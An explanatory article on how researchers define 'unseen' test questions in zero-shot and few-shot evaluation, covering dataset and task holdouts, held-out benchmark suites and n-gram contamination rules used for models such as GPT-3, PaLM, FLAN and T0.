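# What counts as an "unseen" test question in zero-shot and few-shot evaluation

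## What can it mean for a test question to be "seen"?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers that researchers use to score machine-learning models. A test item is one question, together with its answer and any accompanying passage or options. Researchers usually summarize a model's results on all the items in one figure, the headline score, which readers use to predict how the model will do on similar questions. That prediction fails if the model merely stored the answers during training, because stored answers don't help with new questions. Researchers therefore want test items to be "unseen".

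The word "seen" matters most in zero-shot and few-shot evaluation. In a zero-shot test, a model usually gets a question with no worked examples, and in a few-shot test it gets a few first. Both aim to measure how a model handles something new, but researchers disagree about what has to be new. Some require a new dataset or a new type of task. Others search the training data for the question itself, its answer, a rewording of the same problem, or text in the same style.

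### The split between training and test data

For a long time, a test question counted as unseen if it was in a benchmark's test set. Researchers divided one collection of examples into a training set, which model builders could use however they liked, and a test set, on which their models competed. The benchmark's designer generally specified both sets. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, such benchmarks date from the late 1950s and became popular in the late 1980s.

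Splitting a dataset into training and test sets doesn't guarantee that the test questions are unseen. In *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) compared the training and test sets of a group of question-answering datasets and found that four had at least one identical item in both. For example, the training and test sets of ARC-Easy, a dataset of school science questions, contain the same question about which element combines with itself and with hydrogen to form large molecules.

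Lapses of that kind were easy to check when a benchmark's designer had fixed both the training set and the test set. They are harder to check with large language models, because developers choose the training data and other people write the tests. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses general text, much of it from the web. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that developers often keep their training data private, while test designers often publish their tests.

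Published test items can enter training data when a developer collects text from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. Sometimes a model trains on only part of an item. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a model may train on a passage but not on the questions about it. An evaluator who sends items to a company's model over the internet also gives the company a copy, which it may use to train its next model.

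Outsiders can seldom find out whether any of this has happened. Zhang and colleagues examined the documentation of 30 developers' main models, all with results released before September 2024. Only nine had open training data or a usable account of how much their training and test data overlapped. Even developers with full access to the training data can fail to remove test questions from it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues report that they searched their training text for benchmark items and tried to remove them. A bug left some of the overlaps in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

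### Where exposure can happen

Contamination is the presence of test material, exact or altered, in training data. Because training has more than one stage, a question that is absent from the data for one stage can still appear in the data for another.

Pretraining is the hardest stage to inspect because of its size. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). They gave more weight to sources they considered good, so training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times. They dropped four older language-modelling tests from their evaluation because the training data contained all of the Wikipedia text used in those tests.

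Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses far fewer examples, which developers choose. One common form is instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. These examples often come from datasets that resemble benchmarks. People can read small collections by hand. For example, *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) found 33 examples in the chatbot Vicuna's fine-tuning data that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task that several benchmarks test.

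Finally, a model can be deliberately exposed to related material in the prompt. For few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues drew the worked examples at random from the benchmark's own training set. The Winograd benchmark, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, has no separate training set, so they took examples from the same collection that supplied the test items. Such examples give the model the benchmark's format and typical answers just before the question, without changing its parameters.

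A claim that a test question is unseen is incomplete unless it specifies which stage of training the question was absent from. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies studies partly by the stages between which the data differ. A study might compare pretraining data with later training data or with test data, and a single study can make more than one of these comparisons.

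### Three senses of "zero-shot"

The oldest sense comes from image recognition and concerns classes, the categories a model has to tell apart. *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) posed the problem of handling classes or tasks for which a model has a description but no training data. The term "zero-shot" appeared soon after in *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009), which defined the goal as learning a classifier *f*: *X* → *Y* that predicts values of *Y* omitted from the training set. The set of training classes, *Y*<sup>tr</sup>, and the set of test classes, *Y*<sup>ts</sup>, must not overlap.

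In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, a test image counts as unseen only if the training set has no pictures of its category. The model uses a human-written description of the category instead. For example, it might learn from other animals what stripes and hooves look like, then recognize a zebra because the description of a zebra lists both. A new photograph of a horse would not count as unseen if horses were in the training set.

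Researchers disagreed about which stages of training this definition covers. By the mid-2010s they usually began with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and applied their zero-shot method on top. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, noticed that 6 of the 10 supposedly unseen test classes in a popular animal dataset, including the leopard and the giant panda, were among the 1,000 ImageNet classes used to train that network. They argued that this earlier training counts, and made new splits that kept all ImageNet classes out of the test. On the animal dataset's new split, the accuracy of one leading method, ALE, fell from 78.6% to 59.9%.

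Every method had done better on the classes that overlapped with ImageNet than on the rest, so removing the overlap probably explains much of that fall. Some of it may instead have come from the new test animals being harder to recognise. On another dataset, where 7 of the 12 old test classes had overlapped with ImageNet, ALE's accuracy rose from 30.9% to 39.7% after the same correction.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. The paper noted that "zero-shot" in computer vision usually referred to unseen object categories, but used the term more broadly for unseen datasets, as a stand-in for the unseen tasks that Larochelle and colleagues had in mind. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

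Under the older definition, the result would hardly count as zero-shot. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. CLIP's developers gathered 400 million captioned images from the internet using a list of search terms that included the WordNet entries. The training data therefore very likely included captioned pictures of most ImageNet categories, though not ImageNet's own labels.

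Radford and colleagues acknowledged that zero-shot evaluation on many popular image datasets tests how well a model copes with a different source of pictures more than how well it learns a new task. They also said they had repeatedly checked CLIP's performance on full validation sets (labelled data set aside for tuning) during development, which they called "unrealistic for true zero-shot scenarios". Those checks add nothing to the training data, but the results can influence the developers' choices about the model.

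The second main sense came with GPT-3 and depends only on the prompt. Brown and colleagues call a test zero-shot if the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples, one-shot if it contains one example, and few-shot if it contains as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100. The same trained model scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

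This definition doesn't limit what the training data may contain. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase "zero-shot transfer" is ambiguous, and say that they use their own terms without taking a position on whether the model learns a task at test time or recognises a pattern from training. Under their usage, a zero-shot score can come from questions the model has trained on, so they had to study contamination separately.

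The third sense also covers other examples of the same task. Li and Flanigan, also in a footnote, call an evaluation zero-shot only if the model has seen no examples of the task at all, and few-shot only if it has seen a small number. They distinguish between test items appearing in the pretraining data and "task contamination", in which the training data includes other examples of the same task. Suppose a researcher writes new test items and gives them to a model without worked examples. If the training data included solved examples of the same kind of problem, the test is zero-shot by Brown and colleagues' definition but not by Li and Flanigan's.

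It is hard to verify that a task is unseen in the strict sense, meaning that the training data contains no examples of it. Finding examples shows that the task was seen, but finding none is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because the examples may be there in another format or under another name. Few common tasks would count as unseen in this sense for models that have gone through broad instruction tuning.

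Researchers have not settled on one usage. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, apply "zero-shot" to a vision model that gets no task-specific training or examples, which combines the second sense with part of the third. McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, use "any-task inference" instead of "zero-shot" because they care about what a user can do with a finished model, not how its developers trained it.

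### One question, several verdicts

Zero-shot and few-shot studies also disagree on what "seen" means. Hartill, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions*, note these "varying definitions" and distinguish two ways training can help a model with a supposedly new question. One is answer leakage, where the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. The other is stylistic overlap, where the model benefits from subtler similarities in format, phrasing or habit, such as the writing habits of an annotator who wrote questions for both the training and the test set.

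In their own experiments, Hartill and colleagues used dataset disjointness, which counts a question as unseen if it comes from a dataset that they did not use in training. This rule makes their results easier to compare with those of other studies. They labelled two of their six evaluation datasets "partially seen" because these satisfied the rule only in part.

An example from the group's other 2023 paper, on memorisation, illustrates what the rule allows. Hartill and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a small language model, on a mixture of question-answering datasets and tested it on others. One test dataset, QASC, contains multiple-choice science questions, including "What is a tool for indicating air pressure?" The training mixture included Sci-Elem, a set of elementary science questions, one of which was "Which weather instrument measures air pressure?" The correct answer to both is "barometer".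 The pair scores 95.14 on the paper's measure of similarity in meaning, where identical items score about 100.

| An item is seen if training included... | What the pair has in common | Verdict on the QASC item |
|---|---|---|
| any part of its dataset | Nothing: QASC was not in the training mixture | Unseen |
| a long stretch of its text | Only "air pressure", in the wording the authors print | No sign that it was seen |
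| its answer | "barometer" | Seen |
| the same problem in other words | Both ask for the instrument that measures air pressure | Seen |
| the same type of task | Both are multiple-choice science questions | Seen |

The second row depends on how long the shared text must be. Many contamination studies search for n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and Hartill and colleagues say the minimum is usually eight. The Sci-Elem question has only six words, so a match of that length would have to extend into the answer options. Hartill and colleagues print only two options for each item: a seismograph and a barometer for the first, and a barometer and a rain gauge for the second. They note that a search for contiguous text would generally miss pairs like this one.

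All five verdicts concern fine-tuning alone. The QASC question, or a page that answers it, may also have been in BART's pretraining text, and Hartill and colleagues say their method does not rule this out. The pair also does not prove that the model answered from memory of Sci-Elem. The model could have learned what a barometer does from an encyclopedia article during pretraining and used that to choose the right option.

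## Is a question unseen if its dataset or task was left out of training?

Under dataset disjointness, a list of dataset names is enough to classify the QASC question about air pressure as unseen. Other rules also apply to whole datasets but exclude more of them from training, such as every dataset with the same kind of task. All of these rules are easy to apply, but they usually cover only fine-tuning.

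### Leaving out a dataset

Hartill and colleagues, who trained on up to 93 tasks, tested on datasets left out of training, partly to reduce the stylistic overlap that can remain when a single dataset is split into training and test questions. UnifiedQA, a 2020 system, put 20 question-answering datasets into one format. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) describe UnifiedQA as a study of generalization to held-out datasets, as opposed to held-out tasks.

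Comparing dataset names can miss overlap between training and test data, because a dataset's name doesn't show where its items came from. Hartill and colleagues trained on SQuAD, and some questions in the Musique benchmark were built from SQuAD's, which is one reason Musique counts as partially seen. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports a similar overlap for the Tülu 2 chat models. One of their training sets, UltraFeedback, reused prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which the models were also tested.

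### Leaving out a whole task

Dataset disjointness also allows a model to be trained and tested on the same task, using different datasets. For example, a model might be trained on several datasets for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and then tested on an "unseen" NLI benchmark. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) ruled this out in its tests of FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter Google model. The paper sorted 62 datasets into 12 task clusters and counted a dataset as unseen only if instruction tuning had used no dataset from any cluster containing it.

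Let *T* be the set of datasets used in instruction tuning and *D* the test dataset. Dataset disjointness requires only that *D* ∉ *T*. FLAN's rule requires that *T* ∩ *K* = ∅ for every cluster *K* that contains *D*.

This means that each cluster tested needs its own tuned model. To test NLI, Wei and colleagues tuned the pretrained model on other clusters. To test translation, they had to return to the pretrained model and tune it again, this time with NLI included and translation left out. They tested ten types of task, so "FLAN" is the name of a set of models, and no single model produced all the zero-shot scores.

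Some clusters were so alike that leaving out only the one being tested was not enough. Wei and colleagues left out both NLI and paraphrase, in which a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, when they tested either one. They also had separate clusters for reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning, and a third that combined the two. They left out all three when they tested the combined cluster. When they tested one of the other two, they left out that cluster and the combined one.

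Sanh and colleagues used one model, T0, for all their held-out tasks. They too sorted 62 datasets into 12 tasks, then held out every dataset belonging to four of them:

- natural language inference
- coreference resolution, which means working out what a pronoun or phrase refers to
- word sense disambiguation, which means deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts
- sentence completion, which means choosing the most plausible continuation of a text

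"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" held out natural language inference (NLI) from training because most people can do it without ever having trained for it. It held out coreference resolution and word sense disambiguation for the same reason. It also held out sentence completion, because that task might be too similar to NLI. A plausible continuation is often something the opening already implies.

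### What changed with T0++

Sanh and colleagues also trained two variants of T0 on more data, including several tasks they had held out from T0. T0 was trained on 39 datasets. T0+ added ten that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3, including HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. T0++ added six more from the SuperGLUE collection, including coreference and word-sense data. Only NLI and the novel tasks in BIG-bench, a community collection of difficult tests, were still held out from T0++.

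The table gives median accuracy across prompts, in percent, for four of the benchmarks. RTE (Recognising Textual Entailment) is an NLI benchmark.

| Benchmark and task | T0 | T0+ | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 33.65, task unseen | 85.79, dataset seen | 85.65, dataset seen |
| Story Cloze (sentence completion) | 94.71, task unseen | 97.17, task seen | 97.33, task seen |
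| WinoGrande (coreference) | 60.46, task unseen | 61.72, task unseen | 66.54, task seen |
| RTE (NLI) | 81.23, task unseen | 64.98, task unseen | 84.84, task unseen |

The HellaSwag score rose by 52 points once its training set was in the mixture. Some of that gap comes from the prompts, since T0 itself reached 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions. The rules give different answers for Story Cloze and WinoGrande. None of the three models was trained on either dataset, so both count as unseen for all three under dataset disjointness, but T0++ was trained on both tasks using other datasets.

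RTE's median fell by 16 points and then rose by 20, although NLI was kept out of training throughout. A jump in score is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a model has seen a task. The paper's main text describes a rise at each step, which is inconsistent with these figures.

The extra training data also affects comparisons between models. Sanh and colleagues report that T0++ beat FLAN on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. T0++ was trained on COPA, but the FLAN model tested on COPA was not tuned on any dataset from COPA's cluster.

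### Reporting several levels at once

Later studies reported more than one degree of "unseen" for the same model. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, gathered 1,991 tasks from eight existing collections and grouped them into more than 100 categories. They fine-tuned Meta's OPT models on about 1,500 of these tasks and tested them at three levels:

- **New category.** Training included no task from the test task's category.
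- **New dataset in a known category.** Training included other datasets from the category, but not the test dataset.
- **New items from a known dataset.** Training included the dataset's training examples, and the test used its validation or test examples.

A question at the last level would count as seen under dataset disjointness. Iyer and colleagues describe this level as the standard setting for multi-task learning, and it matches the traditional split between training and test data.

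Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, made a similar distinction for models that answer questions about images. They split 26 datasets into 13 for training and 13 for zero-shot testing. Some of the test datasets, such as Flickr30K for image captioning, test a task that training included with other data. Others test one of four tasks that training left out entirely: visual reasoning, video question answering, conversational question answering about images, and image classification.

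The rules differ in how they classify RTE. InstructBLIP's split covers only datasets with images or video, so its row applies the same distinction to RTE by analogy.

| Rule | When RTE is unseen |
|---|---|
| Dataset disjointness | RTE was not in training, even if other NLI datasets were. |
| FLAN | No NLI or paraphrase dataset was in instruction tuning. This holds for the model that took the NLI tests, but not for the models that tested most other clusters. |
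| T0 | No NLI dataset was in training. This holds for T0, T0+ and T0++. |
| OPT-IML | It depends on the level: a new category if training had no NLI data, a new dataset if it had NLI data but not RTE, and new items if it had RTE's own training examples. |
| InstructBLIP | An unseen dataset if training had other NLI data, and an unseen task as well if it had none. |

### Where one task ends and another begins

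Wei and colleagues, who developed FLAN, and Sanh and colleagues, who developed T0, disagreed about which tasks are too similar to NLI to train on before testing on it. Wei and colleagues treated paraphrase as too similar, but T0 was trained on three paraphrase datasets. Sanh and colleagues treated sentence completion as too similar, but the FLAN model tested on NLI was trained on commonsense datasets including HellaSwag, Story Cloze and COPA. RTE, an NLI dataset, is therefore unseen for each model by its own developers' rule, though either team would have had to drop more training data under the other's view of what resembles NLI.

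Sanh and colleagues defend their choice on two grounds. First, two sentences are paraphrases only if each follows from the other, whereas NLI requires entailment in only one direction. One of the researchers checked RTE and another NLI benchmark and found almost no entailment examples that were also paraphrases. Second, they cite an experiment in which training on a paraphrase dataset before RTE's training set gave worse results than training on RTE alone. Neither argument is conclusive, because two tasks can have different items and still require the same skill. The experiment also used a model that was then trained on RTE, so it is weak evidence about a model with no NLI training.

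Question answering is even harder to divide. Wei and colleagues made commonsense reasoning a separate cluster. Sanh and colleagues decided that "commonsense" datasets had too little in common, since they range from everyday physics to American cultural norms, and grouped questions by format instead. They were inconsistent about the ARC science questions, which they put with multiple-choice questions in their discussion but with "closed-book" questions, which a model answers from memory, in their full list of datasets. They also note that ReCoRD, nominally a reading-comprehension dataset, consists entirely of coreference questions, which ask what a phrase refers to. They kept it out of T0's training as part of SuperGLUE, but said that inspecting every dataset for such cases was impractical.

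InstructBLIP's unseen tasks raise the same problem. Dai and colleagues withheld video question answering from training, but their model processes a video as four still frames, and its training included questions about still images. One version scored 41.8% on the video benchmark MSVD-QA, compared with 18.3% for the model it started from. Training on image questions could account for much of that gain.

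A task can also enter training through the wording of the training examples. For variety, Wei and colleagues wrote some templates that reversed a dataset's task, such as asking for a film review when the dataset asks whether a review is positive. An example phrased this way no longer belongs to the task cluster that its dataset's name suggests. Iyer and colleagues removed such templates from the sets they had inherited from FLAN and from the collection behind T0.

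Calculating the clusters from data reduces the guesswork but doesn't remove it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, collected about 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 models and grouped benchmarks that ranked the models similarly. The team still picked the cut-off by hand and moved some benchmarks so that each group had a single format. They used the groups to average scores, not to decide what to leave out of training.

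### What a left-out task can leave in

FLAN's rule covers instruction tuning but not pretraining. FLAN's pretraining data came from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, and may contain examples of the held-out tasks. Sanh and colleagues searched T0's pretraining data for long passages from their test items. For RTE, an unseen task for T0, they found matches for 329 of 3,000 premises (the sentences a model must reason from) and 156 of 3,000 hypotheses (the sentences it must judge). The matching hypotheses were mostly short facts, such as which city is the capital of France.

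Dai and colleagues built InstructBLIP by attaching image components to either Vicuna or FlanT5, language models that had already been instruction-tuned on text. Their lists of training and test datasets cover only the later image-and-text tuning.

Datasets with different names, or even different tasks, can share source text. For example, the same passages may be used in both a question-answering dataset and a question-rewriting dataset. Iyer and colleagues checked each pair of training and test tasks for examples that shared any 13-gram. They examined by hand about 14,000 pairs in which more than 1% of the test examples overlapped with the training task, and removed one of the two tasks if the overlap could give an unfair advantage. They kept pairs that only drew on the same broad resource, such as Wikipedia, and had unrelated answers, so a test item could still include a passage from training.

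A benchmark's own "unseen" label can also be wrong. ToolBench tests whether a system can pick the right web service, or "tool", for a user's request, and its designers labelled some groups of test requests as involving unseen tools or unseen categories of tool. *STUN-Bench* (Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta, 2026) compared the test requests in a later version of the benchmark with ToolBench's pool of training requests. The pool contained all 765 test requests word for word, apart from differences in capitalization and spacing. It also contained other labelled requests for all 172 correct tools in two of the "unseen" groups, so deleting the duplicates would not have made those tools unseen. Of 16 published methods that learn from ToolBench data, only two are reported to exclude the held-out tools from training.

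To measure the effect, Chakraborty and colleagues trained the same search model twice on equal amounts of data, once with examples that named or were labelled with the 172 tools and once without. The model trained with those examples put a correct tool among its top five suggestions for 92.9% of test requests, against 87.3% for the model trained without them. Chakraborty and colleagues call the tools in their corrected split "truly unseen", but specify that they are making no claim about pretraining.

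### Benchmarks that the developers did not consult

Withholding a task from training can show whether training on other tasks improves performance on it. This is less useful to developers of a general-purpose model, who want every common task in the training data. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, included a large amount of mathematics, coding and question-answering data late in its base model's training. Several recent open-model projects instead train on the relevant tasks but don't look at their scores on certain benchmarks until they have finished making decisions about the model.

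*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) divides its benchmarks into a development suite, which guided the choice of data, algorithms and settings, and an "unseen" suite, whose scores the team did not examine while developing the models. The two suites deliberately test the same skills. For example, MATH, a set of competition problems, is in the development suite, and DeepMind Mathematics is in the unseen one. A rule like FLAN's would count both as seen, because the team trained the models on mathematics problems.

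This kind of holdout can reveal whether developers have fitted a model to particular benchmarks. IFEval, in the development suite, tests 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check. Lambert and colleagues wrote IFEval-OOD for the unseen suite, with 52 new kinds of instruction, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The smallest Tülu 3 model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD. Lambert and colleagues concluded that models generally overfit to IFEval, but the new instructions may also be harder.

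Their experiments with the training data are a better test. At an earlier stage of training, leaving out a group of synthetic datasets, one of which targeted precise instructions, cut the IFEval score from 72.8% to 53.6%. The IFEval-OOD score barely changed, going from 17.6% to 18.0%. The model had apparently learned IFEval's own kinds of instruction from that data and little else about following instructions. Leaving out the mathematics data lowered the scores on MATH and DeepMind Mathematics by about the same amount (8 and 9 points), so what the model learned from that data helped on both tests.

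"Unseen" in this sense means that a model's developers had not used the benchmark, so it has to be established separately for each model. Lambert and colleagues say they don't know whether the developers of the rival models in their comparison had used the same benchmarks. The label also doesn't rule out that a model saw the test questions in pretraining. Lambert and colleagues checked their own training data for test items, but they built on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data is not public.

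Olmo 3's developers call four benchmarks "held-out" because they did not run their base models on them before release. The same institute had earlier developed Tülu 3, and one of the four, BIG-Bench Hard, was in that model's development suite. Two others, MMLU-Pro and DeepMind Mathematics, were in Tülu 3's unseen suite, and the institute had already published Tülu 3's scores on both. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reuses the division into development and held-out benchmarks from the report on an earlier model, OLMo 2. That division holds out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which was a development benchmark for Tülu 3. A reused division reflects what the original developers did, so the "held-out" label is accurate for a new model only if its developers also keep those benchmarks out of development.

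*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, defines "held out" more exactly. A test set has "data-design exposure" if a model's failures on it led the developers to write new training examples, and "selection exposure" if they used it to choose a version of the model, a learning rate or a mix of data. It is held out only if it has neither. The developers kept one set of 100 prompts from every model until they had settled on the final version.

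By that standard, some of FLAN's best-known results were not fully held out. Wei and colleagues report that FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, but for that count they picked each dataset's best prompt by its score on labelled development examples, where these existed. Data from tasks left out of instruction tuning therefore still influenced the results. Sanh and colleagues avoided this by reporting the median score over all their prompts and choosing the version of T0 that did best on its training datasets.

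Dataset and task hold-outs are still used alongside the newer sense of "unseen", often with more specific labels. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) presents open models for decisions such as classifying a text. Its developers trained on the training sets of ARC, WinoGrande and two other benchmarks, and describe the corresponding tests as "seen tasks with unseen items". They list other benchmarks separately as held-out datasets. Training and test items in the first group come from the same sources, so a list of dataset names isn't enough to establish that the test items are new. The developers also searched for shared text and dropped 85 test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training data.

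## Is a question unseen if no matching text is found in the training data?

A search for shared text, like the one the Jev models' developers ran, looks for a test item's own words in the training data and ignores the names of datasets and tasks. It can cover pretraining as well as fine-tuning if the searcher has access to the data. It is hard to decide how much text has to match, and developers have chosen different amounts, so the same item can count as seen under one developer's rule and unseen under another's.

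### How text matching works

Researchers first remove trivial differences in the text. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues ignored capital letters, punctuation and spacing, then cut each test item into overlapping n-grams, or runs of *n* words. An item of *w* words has *w* − *n* + 1 n-grams, so a 30-word question contains 18 runs of 13 words. The researchers searched the training data for each n-gram and labelled the item "clean" or "dirty" by applying a threshold to the number of matches.

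Searching for matching text takes little computation compared with training a large model. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model of that name, reports that searching all the training data took about seven hours on an estimated 1,500 processor cores.

Developers use text matching both to filter training data and to label test items, and the matching rules can differ even within one project. When filtering GPT-3's data, Brown and colleagues deleted each matching 13-gram along with a 200-character window around it. They discarded a whole document only if these deletions split it into more than ten pieces. At first they had deleted every document with a match, but this could remove an entire book because a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line of it. The bug in their filter made it fail on long documents.

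The search used to label test items covered all the web documents that had been kept, but the model was trained on only 40% of them. An item could therefore count as seen because it matched a page that the model never trained on.

### The rules for five models

The table gives the labelling rules for five models. The rules for GPT-3, Llama 2 and Llama 3 come from the developers' reports, which for Llama 3 is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Zhang and colleagues quote OpenAI's rule for GPT-4, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the rule for Google's PaLM.

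| Model | When a test item counts as seen |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Training data contains any run of *n* words from the item (*n* is usually 8 to 13), or the whole item if it is shorter. |
| PaLM | Training data contains at least 70% of the item's 8-grams. |
| GPT-4 | Training data contains any of three 50-character stretches drawn at random from the item, after removal of spaces and symbols. |
| Llama 2 | There is no single cut-off. The score is the share of the item's tokens that lie in matching stretches of more than 10 tokens, with up to four mismatches allowed. Below 20% is "clean" and 80% or more is "dirty". |
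| Llama 3 | Matching 8-grams cover more than a set share of the item's tokens. The share differs between benchmarks. |

In GPT-3's overlap check, the number of consecutive words that must match, *n*, depends on the benchmark. Brown and colleagues set it to the 5th percentile of the benchmark's item lengths in words, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 13. For word puzzles such as anagrams, they matched runs of two words.

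PaLM's rule measures the share of a test item's 8-grams that appear in the training data, while Llama 3's measures the share of its tokens covered by matching 8-grams. Suppose a 30-token item shares a single run of 15 consecutive tokens with the training data. Eight of its 23 8-grams match, or 35%, but they cover half of its tokens. Llama 3's developers chose each benchmark's threshold based on its effect on scores. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, they found so much overlap even at high thresholds that they suggested using another method.

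Small changes to a rule can greatly change how much text it flags. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) applied versions of two of these rules in reverse, to find training text that overlaps with a benchmark. Both used a 70% threshold. For SQuAD, PaLM's rule flagged 0.04% of the training data using 4-grams, and Llama 2's flagged 76% using 6-grams.

Papers also differ in what they count as one gram. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks as training data, counts an English word as one gram and a Chinese character as half, so a 13-gram can be 26 Chinese characters. Papers even disagree about the match length PaLM used. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) lists it as 13 tokens, whereas both *Llama 2* and the survey give 8-grams.

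### One question under three rules

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented 30-word question, to which the answer is 15:

> A farmer has a tank with ninety litres of rainwater and gives her beans six litres every morning. How many days will the water last if no more rain falls?

A web page in the training data has the same question with five words changed:

> A farmer has a tank with ninety litres of rainwater and gives her **peas** six litres **each** morning. How many **mornings** will the **supply** last if no more rain **comes**?

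Under GPT-3's rule, with *n* = 13, an item counts as seen if even one of its 13-grams appears in the training data. This item has 18 13-grams, and the one made up of its first 13 words appears there, so the item counts as seen.

**PaLM's rule.** Six of the item's 23 8-grams match. That is 26%, well short of 70%, so the item is unseen.

GPT-4's rule ignores spaces and punctuation and checks whether any of three randomly chosen 50-character stretches of the question appear in the training data. This question has 123 characters, which gives 74 possible stretches, and only four of them match. The chance of drawing at least one of those four is roughly 15%, so the question will probably count as unseen. Because the draw is random, two evaluators could apply the rule to the same data and reach opposite verdicts.

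The position of the changed words matters as much as their number. The next table compares this page with two others that also change five words. One replaces the last five words, so the question ends "assuming it stays completely dry". The other changes words throughout the question, replacing "tank" with "barrel", "her" with "the", "every" with "each", "days" with "mornings" and "water" with "supply".

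| Where the five changes fall | GPT-3's rule | PaLM's rule | GPT-4's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last five words | Seen (13 of 18 match) | Seen (18 of 23, or 78%) | Seen, with a probability of about 99% |
| After the 13th word | Seen (1 of 18) | Unseen (6 of 23, or 26%) | Unseen, with a probability of about 85% |
| Spread throughout | Unseen (none) | Unseen (none) | Unseen |

A reader of any of the three pages would learn how to answer the test question.

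Rules that tolerate gaps detect this overlap better. If each word is one token, the first 29 words of the page with "peas" count as a single matching stretch under Llama 2's rule, despite four mismatches. At least 25 of the item's 30 words (83%) match, so the item is "dirty".

Alibaba's filter for its Qwen2 models, which Zhang and colleagues also quote, uses the longest common subsequence. This is the longest list of tokens that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other tokens come between them. The subsequence must contain at least 13 tokens and make up at least 60% of the shorter text. All three pages meet that condition because they keep 25 of the 30 words in order. But Alibaba describes the condition as a further constraint added to n-gram matching, so the filter may still miss a copy that shares no n-gram with the test item.

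### Matches that don't matter

A match shows that part of an item was in the training data, but that part may not help the model answer the question. Brown and colleagues' rule flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks: QuAC, SQuAD 2 and DROP. In every match they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question or its answer. The model could have learned background information from the passage, but could not have memorised the answer to a specific question.

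Their rule also flagged 25% of the examples in a German-English translation test. The matches were in one language only, mostly snippets of news stories, and none included a sentence paired with its translation.

The conclusions a search can support therefore depend on which part of the item the researchers look for. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, checks only the passage when an item has one. It sorts items into Llama 2's three bands by the share of their 50-character stretches that appear in the collection. A reading-comprehension item it labels "dirty" may still have a question that never appeared in training.

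Stock phrases also cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test: "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". The phrase is 14 words long, so it contains two 13-grams. A single copy in the training data would be enough for GPT-3's rule to flag every LSAT question that uses it. Such a match suggests that the training data included LSAT questions or similar ones, but not that it included the flagged question.

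Some developers ignore common phrases when they check for matching text. Brown and colleagues' filter skipped any 13-gram that appeared in more than ten training documents, because most of these were cultural phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text. Apple's filter also skips n-grams that reach a "common-usage" threshold of 1,000.

Shorter n-grams produce more accidental matches. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a model that screens prompts for attacks on AI systems, first compared training examples with its test sets using runs of four characters. That rule removed 92–96% of the candidate examples, so the paper switched to runs of three words.

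### Copies that a search misses

*Beyond Rephrasing* flags any document that shares a 13-gram with a test item, and describes the resulting counts as upper bounds on true leakage. They are upper bounds only for verbatim copies because, as the paper acknowledges, the search doesn't catch paraphrases.

Reordering can hide a copy without changing any words. If a web page puts the farmer question's second sentence before its first, 16 of the 23 8-grams (69.6%) still match. That is just below PaLM's threshold, so the item counts as unseen. GPT-3's rule would still flag it, because the 18-word first sentence is intact.

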